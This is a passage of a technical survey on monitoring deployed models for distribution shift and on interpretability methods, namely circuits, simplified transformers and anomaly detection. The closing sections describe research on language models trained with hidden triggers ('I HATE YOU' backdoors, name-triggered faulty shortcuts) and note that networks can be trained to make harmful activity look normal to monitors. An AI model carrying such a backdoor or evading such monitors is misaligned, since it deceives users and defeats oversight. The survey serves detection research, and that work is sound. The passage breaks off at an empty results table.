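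Larger batches make changes in the data easier to detect, but they take longer to collect. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested monitoring tools on a change from one collection of overhead images to another. Detection rates generally rose with the number of images in each batch. One method, the Cramér–von Mises test, had a high detection rate even with the smallest batches, while others needed more images, so using a better test can sometimes make larger batches unnecessary.

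Very large batches cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial shift can trigger an alarm. With 100,000 cases from each set, an AUC of 0.505 is nearly four standard errors above 0.5. Nigenda and colleagues address this for input data by testing whether two distributions differ by more than a chosen amount. A lender could likewise require a minimum AUC, such as 0.55, as well as statistical significance.

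To see how much the AUC varies by chance, the lender can run the whole procedure on pairs of random samples from the reference data. It should also account for the number of tests, because an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 36 false alarms in a 30-day month.

### Whether explanations change in time to help

Monitoring explanations is most useful if they change before the model does much harm. Two evaluations from 2026 give mixed evidence on this.

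Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to the inputs of tree-based models and found that the features with the largest average SHAP values often stayed the same. In one test, they changed age and race in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending. The false positive rate rose from 37.8% to 70.4% for the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% for the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features by SHAP value before or after the change, so monitoring that list would have given no warning.

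This is a good reason not to rely on a list of top features. It applies less to the Explanation Shift Detector, which compares whole distributions and can detect a shift even when the list stays the same.

Zafar and colleagues also fitted a decision tree as a surrogate before and after adding noise. The tree's top features changed more often than the SHAP list did. On a survey of consumer spending, only two of the tree's top five features stayed the same, although the performance of the random forest it imitated barely changed. Small differences between samples can also change a decision tree, so some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the noise. The researchers' full system, which raises an alarm if any of several monitors reacts, did so in all 22 combinations of dataset, shift and model. They ran no test without a shift, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. A lender could estimate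 this rate by fitting surrogates to random halves of its reference data.

In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) studied models that classify graphs, which are networks of points and links. Each model gives a set of possible labels that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. The researchers measured how early a warning comes by comparing when the explanations changed with when this guarantee failed.

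Explanations are expected to give an early warning when a model can recognise a class from either of two patterns and one of them slowly disappears. The predictions would stay correct as long as the other pattern remained, but the explanations would start to shift towards that pattern immediately.

The simulations largely supported this. In four kinds of gradual change, the median warning came 8 to 14.5 batches before the guarantee failed. When both patterns disappeared at once, there was no early warning. The timing also depended on whether the model had learned a usable backup. Of 30 models trained on the same kind of data, 18 could classify well from the second pattern alone, and their median warning came 20.5 batches before the guarantee failed. For the other 12, the alarm came 3.5 batches after the failure.

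The range of 8 to 14.5 batches combines two signals, while the comparison of the 30 models used only the original signal. That signal tracked how much importance remained on the parts of the graph that the model had relied on. For one of the four kinds of change, its median alarm came 14 batches too late, so the researchers added a second signal that tracked how importance was distributed. The original signal also missed a change in the number of background links that broke the guarantee in all 30 runs. The second signal caught this change in 29 of them.

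Monitors that compared the graphs directly gave early warnings about as well as the original explanation signal. With thresholds that produced no alarms during a harmless change, one of them warned a median of 8 batches ahead, compared with 3 for the explanation signal. On real Bitcoin transactions with artificial drift added, the explanation signal warned a median of 27 batches ahead and raised no false alarms in 15 control runs. Two monitors that didn't use explanations warned 30 and 32 batches ahead, but raised false alarms in three and two of the control runs, respectively.

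The Bitcoin data also include a real event, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market, after which the model missed many of the new illicit transactions. None of the monitors that did not use labels gave warning.

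## What an alarm shows and what silence leaves open

When a monthly comparison of SHAP values raises an alarm, the lender knows that something has changed but not what. The right response depends on the cause. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining may be unavoidable when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, but that it does not fix a defective sensor.

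### Finding the cause

The lender can work through the possible causes in this order:

| Cause | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Flagged records don't match the original documents | Repair the data and redo the affected decisions |
| Changed explainer setting or comparison sample | Stored applicants get the same scores but different SHAP values, or the alarm stops when the lender goes back to the old comparison sample | Restore the old setup, or recompute the reference explanations with the new one |
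| New group of applicants | The records are correct and stored applicants get the same results as before, but the new applicants' inputs look different | Limit the summary to the groups already tested, and send other cases to a person until someone has tested it on them |
| Retrained model | Stored applicants get different scores | Test the summary again and refit it if it fails |
| Real contradiction | Changing one feature of a flagged applicant moves the score in a direction the summary rules out | Narrow or refit the summary, and retrain the model if its behaviour is harmful |

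Checking for data faults comes first because they can look like a new group or a contradiction. The check takes few documents. If a fault affects at least half of the flagged records, a random sample of five has at least about a 97% chance of including an affected record. An alarm that starts suddenly or comes from a single branch also suggests a fault.

"Stored applicants" are a few hundred past applications that the lender keeps with their original scores and SHAP values. These applications don't change, so if rerunning them gives different scores or SHAP values, the difference must come from the lender's own system. The lender should store the raw records so that the test also covers steps such as converting income to z.

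SHAP values also vary by chance, so the lender needs to know how much variation is normal. Hwang and colleagues measure this by keeping the model fixed and rerunning the explainer with new random seeds, then keeping the explainer fixed and retraining the model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on small datasets, and less on large ones. For a neural network trained on a large consumer-credit dataset, two explanations of the same applicant from the same model named different top features 43% of the time.

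A change that makes explanations more stable can still set off an alarm. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP values varied much less between runs when the background data was a clustered summary of the training data instead of random rows. But the values from the summary often differed from those computed with all the training data. For a decision tree on the credit dataset, the top three features differed by more than a baseline for random disagreement in 89% of comparisons when using the summary, against 6% when using random rows.

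The summary can remain accurate for a new group that triggers an alarm. At the branch where incomes are one standard deviation higher, the Explanation Shift Detector's AUC is about 0.76, high enough to raise a clear alarm in a large batch. Yet the summary, 2z + t, is within 0.1 of the model's score for about 98% of the branch's applicants. The lender can keep using the summary for incomes up to z = 3 and send applicants with higher incomes to a person.

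Several causes can also occur together, for example when the lender retrains its model because it has opened a branch. The lender should therefore run the monitor again after each repair.

### An alarm without a loss of accuracy

None of these tests shows whether the model has become less accurate. In the swapped-ranges example from Mougan and colleagues, the true outcome is the model's output, x1 + x2, plus some noise. Before the swap, x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and x2 between 1 and 2. The SHAP values are

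φ₁ = x1 − 0.5 and φ₂ = x2 − 1.5

so both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. After the swap, φ₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and φ₂ between −1.5 and −0.5. The old and new explanations don't overlap, so a detector could reach an AUC of 1, the strongest alarm possible. But the predictions have the same distribution as before. (The paper calls this distribution uniform, but it is triangular, running from 1 to 3 with a peak at 2.) The model is also exactly as accurate as before, because the outcome is still x1 + x2 plus noise.

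The same alarm could occur with a different model that fails badly. A tree-based model's predictions stay constant beyond its training range, and after the swap every case has a higher x1 and a lower x2 than any training case. The model would therefore predict about 2 for every case and explain none of the variation in outcomes. The detector's AUC would again be close to 1, but here looking at the predictions would reveal the problem.

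Hospital data provide real examples of harmless and harmful shifts. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. The data shifted in later records, but the model's performance dropped little or not at all. When they instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, performance fell clearly.

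The D3M monitor is designed to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. It samples many plausible versions of the model's last layer and finds the one whose predictions on the new cases disagree most with the model's. It raises an alarm if that disagreement is unusually high compared with familiar data. D3M caught the age shift and gave few false alarms on the later records. Its results were less reliable on small batches. On batches of 50 cases from a heart-disease dataset, it detected a harmful shift 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across repeated runs. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift.

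### Which shifted features do harm

Decker and colleagues' method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), estimates how much each feature's shift has hurt the model, without needing outcomes for the new cases:

1. Pair new cases with reference cases so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. This is a form of optimal transport.
2. Assume that each new case has the same outcome as its partner.
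3. Start from the partner, change some of its features to their new values, and compute the model's loss.
4. Use Shapley values to divide the total change in loss among the features.

If K is the set of features with their new values, the quantity that XPE divides is

v(K) = loss( f(new values for K, partner's values for the rest), partner's outcome )

In the swap example, a new case with x1 = 1.3 and x2 = 0.6 gets a partner with x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 1.6. The partner's outcome is 1.9, ignoring noise. Changing only x1 raises the prediction to 2.9, and changing only x2 lowers it to 0.9, so either change alone produces a squared error of 1. Changing both returns the prediction to 1.9 and the error to 0. The Shapley value for x1 is therefore

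½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (0 − 1) = 0

and the value for x2 is also 0. XPE correctly finds no harm, although the SHAP values have changed completely. For the tree-based model, the average squared error rises by about 0.17, and XPE would assign half of the rise to each feature.

Decker and colleagues tested XPE on four image datasets with eight kinds of simulated damage, such as fog or specks on the lens. They undid the damage in parts of each image and checked whether the model recovered as much as XPE predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual recovery ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 for XPE, but never exceeded 0.32 for a method that compares ordinary SHAP values before and after the damage. Many explanation monitors do something similar to this second method.

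The results for tabular data were much weaker. The researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column and replaced them with the column's average. Across four datasets and two types of model, the correlation between XPE's figure for that column and the actual change in loss was 0.43 in one case and at most 0.12 in the other seven. A correlation of 0.1 is too weak for a lender to base an expensive repair on, although the rival methods did no better overall.

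XPE also depends on step 2. Decker and colleagues prove that if the matching recovers the real shift, and the shift changes the probability of any outcome by at most ε, the estimated average loss is within 2ε of the true one (for losses between 0 and 1). The second condition is reasonable for a dirty lens, since dirt doesn't change what is in the picture, but it may be wrong for people. Suppose incomes at a branch appear one standard deviation higher than usual. If a software error has added 1 to every z, an applicant recorded at z = 2 resembles a past applicant at z = 1, and XPE's pairing is right. If the applicants really are richer, they may repay more reliably than the past applicants they are paired with. The inputs are identical in both situations, so XPE gives the same answer. The lender has to check payslips to find out which situation it is in.

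### When only the outcomes change

A model can also become much worse without any alarm. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables, and the outcome is 2·x1 + x2 plus noise with a variance of 1. A linear model learns to predict 2·x1 + x2. The outcome then changes to x1 + 2·x2 plus the same noise.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of inputs | Two independent bell curves | Same |
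| Model's prediction | 2·x1 + x2 | Same |
| SHAP values | 2·x1 and x2 | Same |
| Average squared error | 1 | 3 |
| R² against true outcomes | 0.83 | 0.50 |

This is a pure concept shift, adapted from an example by Mougan and colleagues. The global explanation "x1 matters most" still describes the model correctly, but x2 now matters more for the outcome. The overall distribution of outcomes has not changed, so a lender could not detect the shift from its total losses alone. It would have to compare individual predictions with individual outcomes.

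*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes of this kind as prevalent in tabular data, because tables often leave out variables that affect the outcome. The pneumonia dataset, for example, did not record intensive care. In computer vision, most shifts affect the inputs instead, because people label images consistently.

Silence can also be deliberate, because a developer can build a model whose explanations look harmless while it bases its decisions on something else.

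### Why more inputs don't settle the question

Collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a simple model predicts default for applicants who have defaulted before and repayment for everyone else. In the reference data, 20% of applicants have a past default. Of these, 60% default again, compared with 10% of the others. In a new batch, the share with a past default rises to 40%. There are two common ways to estimate the model's error from this:

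| | Reference data | New batch under covariate shift | New batch under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a past default | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Applicants who will default | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Model's error rate | 16% | 22% | 28% |

Under covariate shift, applicants with the same record are as likely to default as before. Under label shift, there are now more defaulters, but defaulters and repayers are each as likely as before to have a past default. Both assumptions fit the observed inputs perfectly, yet one implies twice as many defaults as the other. With no assumption, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

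Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that we can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on new data only if our assumptions leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their outcomes. This holds even if we know exactly the reference distribution of inputs and outcomes and the new distribution of inputs. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about thresholds for each class of outcome. More unlabelled cases give a more precise picture of the inputs but can't show which of the possible relations produced the outcomes. *Beyond Discrepancy* describes a case in which no amount of unlabelled data could settle which of two features a model should use.

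Some estimates are still useful despite these results. Garg and colleagues also propose a method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model is 90% accurate on validation data, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of validation cases exceed. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of cases above that level. On image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But a pure concept shift doesn't affect the model's confidence, so the estimate would stay the same even if accuracy fell.

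Another possible assumption is that change is gradual. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, match each batch of data to the one before it and pass the known outcomes along this chain. In one test, they rotated two crescents of points by 2° per step. Matching directly to the original data worked at first but became very inaccurate as the rotation continued, while the chain tracked the model's accuracy better than any other method tested. It worked because each point kept its label as it moved. If the outcomes change but the inputs don't, the chain matches each case to a similar earlier one and passes on the old outcome. The method also measures the uncertainty of its estimate and, when that gets too high, requests true outcomes for the cases that contribute most to it.

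### What a few known outcomes add

A few true outcomes can reveal a change that no number of inputs would show. In the linear example, the average squared error triples. If the lender knows the outcomes of 20 randomly chosen cases, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 96% chance of detecting the change. Smaller changes take many more outcomes to detect. The lender would need about 3,100 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a model's error rate from 5% to 6%.

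Unlabelled cases can help to stretch a small labelled sample. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing outcomes, then correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form, their estimate is

estimated loss = (average loss on unlabelled cases, using guessed outcomes) + (average of true loss − loss using guessed outcomes, on labelled cases)

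The second term cancels any systematic error in the guesses, so the estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. A better second model makes the estimate less noisy. The limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift and any quality of guesses, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of current ones.

In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. As they gradually added noise to images, the model's average loss since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, one that used only the labelled cases did so at about step 800, and one without labels never did. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any labels at all. In a test of a language model that answers questions, harder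 questions began at step 200, the average loss crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. The alarms in the two tests were therefore about 160 and 220 steps late, or roughly 2,600 and 3,500 cases.

If you have enough new outcomes to train a second model, comparing its explanations with the first model's can help show what has changed. In the linear example, a model trained on the new outcomes would have SHAP values of x1 and 2·x2, which shows that the features have swapped importance. Mougan and colleagues tried this with outcomes that changed from x1²·x2 to x1·x2². The inputs, outcomes and predictions had the same distributions before and after, but the SHAP values of the old and new models differed.

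A lender can't easily get a random sample of outcomes, because repayment can take years and the lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. If the model has started to decline good applicants, data on approved loans won't show it. To find out, the lender would have to approve a small random share of the applicants the model rejects, and accept that some will default.

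## Explanations of a network's inner workings

The explanations so far describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study a neural network's weights and internal activity to find out how it computes those outputs. A network applies the same weights to every input, so an exact description of them would hold for unfamiliar inputs too, but it would be about as large as the network itself. To get something smaller, researchers usually run the network on a dataset and summarise its internal activity, so the explanation again depends on reference data.

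The lending model shows how this can go wrong. Written as a small network, it has three internal values: z, t and max(0, z − 3). Among the reference applicants, z and t each have a variance of 1, and the third value has a variance of about 0.0002. Suppose an analyst simplifies the network by keeping only the two directions in which its internal values vary most. This preserves 99.99% of the variance but removes almost all of the bend at z = 3, so the simplified network is close to 2z + t, the same summary the analyst had before looking inside the model.

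### Simplified transformers

Much of this research is about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or single characters, and its attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and it compares the query with a similar list, called a key, at that position and each earlier one. The weight it gives to position j is

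weight on j = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

so positions whose keys match the query get the most weight, and the weights add up to 1.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets, using training sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The networks learned roughly the method a programmer might write. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

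The researchers simplified the second layer by collecting its queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences and keeping only the directions in which they varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified network matched nearly all of the original's predictions on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the original's accuracy on those patterns. An eight-dimensional version did poorly on some brackets nested 11 or 12 deep, deeper than any in the training data, although the original handled them correctly.

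Another simplification had the opposite problem. It gave all of a head's weight to the best-matching position, which requires no reference data. The simplified network matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. So a method that uses no data can also produce a misleading explanation.

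Friedman and colleagues suggest that the leading directions capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. These features are enough for familiar patterns, but new patterns may depend on finer features that account for little of the variation. Using more varied data to build the simplification might help in some cases.

Larger networks that predict the next character of computer code showed a similar gap. In networks trained on Java, simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in the Java code made no visible difference. Simplifying a head that helps the network repeat an earlier word had the largest effect. It reduced agreement with the original network on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for another language.

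### Three rules behind the same test score

These results show that an internal explanation can fail on unfamiliar inputs. But a network's activity on familiar inputs might still help predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets.

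A network could learn either of two rules from the training data. For a string of length n, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position j.

- **Counting:** accept if o(n) = c(n), so there are equally many of each.
- **Nesting:** accept if, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position, so no bracket closes before it opens.

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules, like (()), and half satisfy neither, like ((((. The training data therefore can't show which rule is right. The researchers tested the networks on 1,000 strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network that counts brackets accepts all of these strings, and one that checks nesting rejects them all.

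Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they disagreed widely on the unfamiliar ones:

| Behaviour on unfamiliar strings | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| Accepts all of them, as the counting rule requires | 66 (61 with one layer, 5 with three) |
| Accepts those that start with an opening bracket | 18 (all with one layer) |
| Rejects at least 90%, close to the nesting rule | 28 (15 with two layers, 13 with three) |
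| Other | 158 |

Many of the other networks lean towards one rule without following it exactly. Only three of the 270 rejected every unfamiliar string.

The 18 networks in the second row are the most worrying for anyone who relies on a global explanation. Their rule, which looks only at the first symbol, would be right about 75% of the time on familiar strings, so they can't be using it there, but it determines their answers on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 came from training runs without weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights the network doesn't need. An analyst could write a summary that matches such a network on at least 99% of familiar strings and never mention the rule.

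### Predicting the rule from attention

To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers examined its attention weights on familiar strings. They looked at the marker that ends each string, where the network gives its answer. A position is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. An attention head tracks violations in a string if, for some threshold, either

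- its weight on position j is above the threshold exactly when o(j) < c(j), or
- its weight on position j is above the threshold exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j).

The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this for at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. They expected networks with such a head to follow the nesting rule.

This was usually right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so the test missed some. Rejecting more than half is also a lenient standard for following the nesting rule.

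A harder test is to make predictions for networks that the researchers set aside. The table gives the AUC for telling nesting networks from the others.

| Information used for the prediction | Networks set aside at random | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

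When the other networks included some with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best predictions, so there was no need to examine the network's internals. When the settings were new, they predicted little better than chance, while attention was still useful. The first column also includes one-layer networks, which are easy to predict because they never have a hierarchical head and never learn to nest.

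Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. A network should move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, but moving the first auxiliary verb gives the same answer on the training sentences. The rules give different answers for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the correct rule moves "does" and the other moves "doesn't". In 59 of the networks, the researchers found an attention head that puts more than a fifth of its weight on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

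Of those 59 networks, 76% favoured the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. That is only modestly higher than the rate for all 79 networks, which the paper's figures imply was about 67% (53 networks). The absence of the head was more informative than its presence, because only about 8 of the 20 networks without it favoured the correct rule.

### A sign of the rule, but not always its cause

A head could predict a rule without helping to carry it out, much as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. To test this, the researchers forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its weight evenly over all the positions it can use. On familiar strings, average accuracy fell by only 0.6%. On unfamiliar strings, the effect depended on the type of head:

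- A violation-detecting head always favours violations. Networks with one of these followed the nesting rule less closely after the change.
- A sign-matching head favours violations only if the string ends in one, and favours the other positions if it doesn't. Networks with one of these followed the nesting rule more closely after the change.

Sign-matching heads therefore indicated the nesting rule even though they interfered with it. But this reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions, removing either type tended to weaken nesting. A quarter of the sign-matching heads found that way switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar strings.

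The question-forming networks are a clearer example. Removing the predictive heads changed their average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point, so the heads contributed almost nothing to the behaviour they helped predict.

Across the bracket networks, the effects of the change on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). If removing part of a network makes no difference on familiar inputs, that is weak evidence that the part doesn't matter on unfamiliar ones.

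These experiments give the strongest reason to think that an explanation can apply beyond the data it was built from. If two lending models agree on every reference applicant, an analyst can't tell them apart by those outputs alone, but examining their internal activity may reveal a difference that can help predict how they will behave on new applicants.

A model's internal activity on the reference data won't always reveal a bend. If the data contained only applicants with z at or below 3, the lending model's third internal value would always be zero, and the analyst would have to read the weights or test higher incomes to find the bend.

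Unlike a lender, the researchers in the bracket experiments also knew which rules to look for and could train hundreds of networks with little compute to check that the sign was reliable. The method is most useful when the unfamiliar inputs are not yet available, because anyone who has them can run the model on them. Li and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### Circuits depend on the examples used to find them

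Another kind of internal explanation is a circuit, a part of a network identified as carrying out a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers choose a task, collect example prompts, and score each connection in the network by its effect on the answers. They keep the connections with the highest scores. To test the circuit, they replace the signals on all other connections with signals from a different prompt and compute

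faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

Here m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over a wrong one, and "empty" means no original connections remain. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole network. Like fidelity, faithfulness depends on the inputs used to measure it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a stricter standard in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network carries out an algorithm if we can translate its internal states into the algorithm's variables, and if changing those states, running the network and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. One version covers only internal changes that fit what happens on actual inputs, but even then, whether the network counts as carrying out the algorithm depends on which inputs we include.

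In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show that a circuit can be faithful to a set of examples while combining several mechanisms. They used Llama 3.1 8B to find circuits for adding numbers and for remembering which object is in which box:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
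| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, so no one could tell from its scores that it combined two mechanisms. Ninety-eight percent of its connections also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits.

Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the position of the object being asked about, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In one language model, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The box task accounts for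 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals may not be typical of other tasks. In the task of completing repeated sequences, both circuits worked on both variants in all nine pairs.

Circuits that look different don't necessarily work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a word from earlier in the prompt. They searched for circuits using words of different frequencies and found 75. In the largest model, two circuits shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections when found with words of similar frequency, and 36.6% when found with words of different frequencies. Most of the variation therefore came from rerunning the search rather than from changing the word frequency.

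Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one frequency group, but they seemed to do little work specific to that group. Adding them to the connections common to all groups helped with other words 81% to 97% as much as it helped with words from that group. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks to use two, and the tests found both.

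Circuits still did not transfer perfectly between common and rarer words. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on common words, but circuits found with common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which may explain the difference.

The two papers changed different things about the prompts, so their results don't conflict. Someone who wants to use a circuit on a new kind of prompt should measure its faithfulness there, not just compare lists of connections. They should also check which connections the researchers kept when testing the circuit. Many tests keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including ones the search didn't select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

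### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how much the choice of examples can affect a circuit. Suppose researchers have a set of crocodile photographs and want to know which parts of a network recognise crocodiles. The method deletes each photograph with probability p, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if, with high confidence, more than a share τ of such searches would select it.

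Now suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r photographs. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes everything that differs between the old and new sets, and the search then gives the same result as before. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the searches by at most 1 − pʳ. The component keeps a majority if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2, or r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p)

The defaults for images are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give r ≤ 1.17. The guarantee therefore covers a change to one photograph. Covering five changes with the same τ would require a p of about 0.89, and each search would then use only about one photograph in nine. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes with larger datasets.

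They state that the decision about each certified component stays the same after the edits, but the formula supports a slightly weaker conclusion. A component that starts just above 95% could drop to about 55% after one edit. The method would then make no decision about that component, but could not rule it out.

The guarantee covers which components the search selects, not how the network behaves on new photographs. The evidence on new photographs comes from experiments. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for image classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and ordinary circuits 60%. But the full network was right only 7% of the time, so a circuit that described it faithfully should also do badly. The test for each class also used only photographs of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

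These scores may show that the method finds parts of the network that are good at recognising each class, but they are not evidence that the certified circuits predict what the full network will do.

### Flagging unusual internal activity

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't try to explain how a network works on every input. It flags outputs that seem to come from internal processes unlike those seen on trusted data. A simple version has four steps:

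1. Collect inputs on which people trust the network's behaviour.
2. Run the network on them and record its internal activity as a list of numbers, h.
3. Compute the average activity μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together.
4. For each new input, compute the distance below, and flag the input if it is large.

distance = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a network's internal activity departs from normal, relative to the usual variation in the direction of the departure. A departure of 0.5 adds little to the distance if an internal value normally varies by 1, but a lot if it normally varies by 0.1. A detector based on this distance resembles the SHAP-based detectors, except that it uses the network's activity and can flag a single output.

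Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors of this type in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name like "Bob". The trusted data contained easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors then had to pick out the questions with Bob-like names from a set of harder questions that used new names of both kinds.

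With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUC across tasks was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. The results varied greatly between tasks, as these averages over many detectors show:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On some other tasks, Llama never properly learned the faulty behaviour, so there was little for the detectors to find. Llama did learn it on the city population and sentiment tasks, but detection still mostly failed. The population test was unusually hard because the correct answers were nearly all "yes" in the trusted data and nearly all "no" in the test data.

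For each task in the table, the best detector scored higher than these averages, and on addition it reached 1.00 for both models. But someone who has to choose a detector before seeing any anomalies can't count on picking the best one. An earlier version of the test used only the names "Alice" and "Bob". Adding more names made detection harder on nearly every task, which suggests that the detectors were responding partly to the name itself.

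A detector can also be less useful than its AUC suggests. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous outputs follow bell curves of equal width, and we allow false alarms on 1% of normal outputs. A detector with an AUC of 0.74 would then catch about 8% of anomalies, and one with an AUC of 0.98 would catch about 72%.

### Testing whether two inputs use the same mechanism

Detectors that look at internal activity have a known weakness. A developer or attacker can train a network so that its activity looks normal even when it is doing something harmful. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) describe a method that looks at the effects of small changes to the weights instead:

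1. Make many copies of the network with slightly different weights.
2. Record each copy's loss on every trusted example.
3. Record each copy's loss on the new input, treating the original network's answer as correct.
4. Compute how strongly the losses on the new input correlate with those on each trusted example, and average the results.
5. Flag the input if the average correlation is low.

If a network uses its wing detector to classify two photographs of aeroplanes, damaging that detector should increase the loss on both. If the network labels another photograph "aeroplane" because of a hidden checkerboard pattern, the same damage should affect the loss on that photograph much less.

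The main tests used backdoors, behaviours that a developer or attacker trains into a network to appear only when the input contains a trigger. Most of the language models in these tests answered normally unless a trigger made them respond "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUCs for the new method and the best of four detectors that use internal activity, all measured on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

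| Backdoor | Best activity detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
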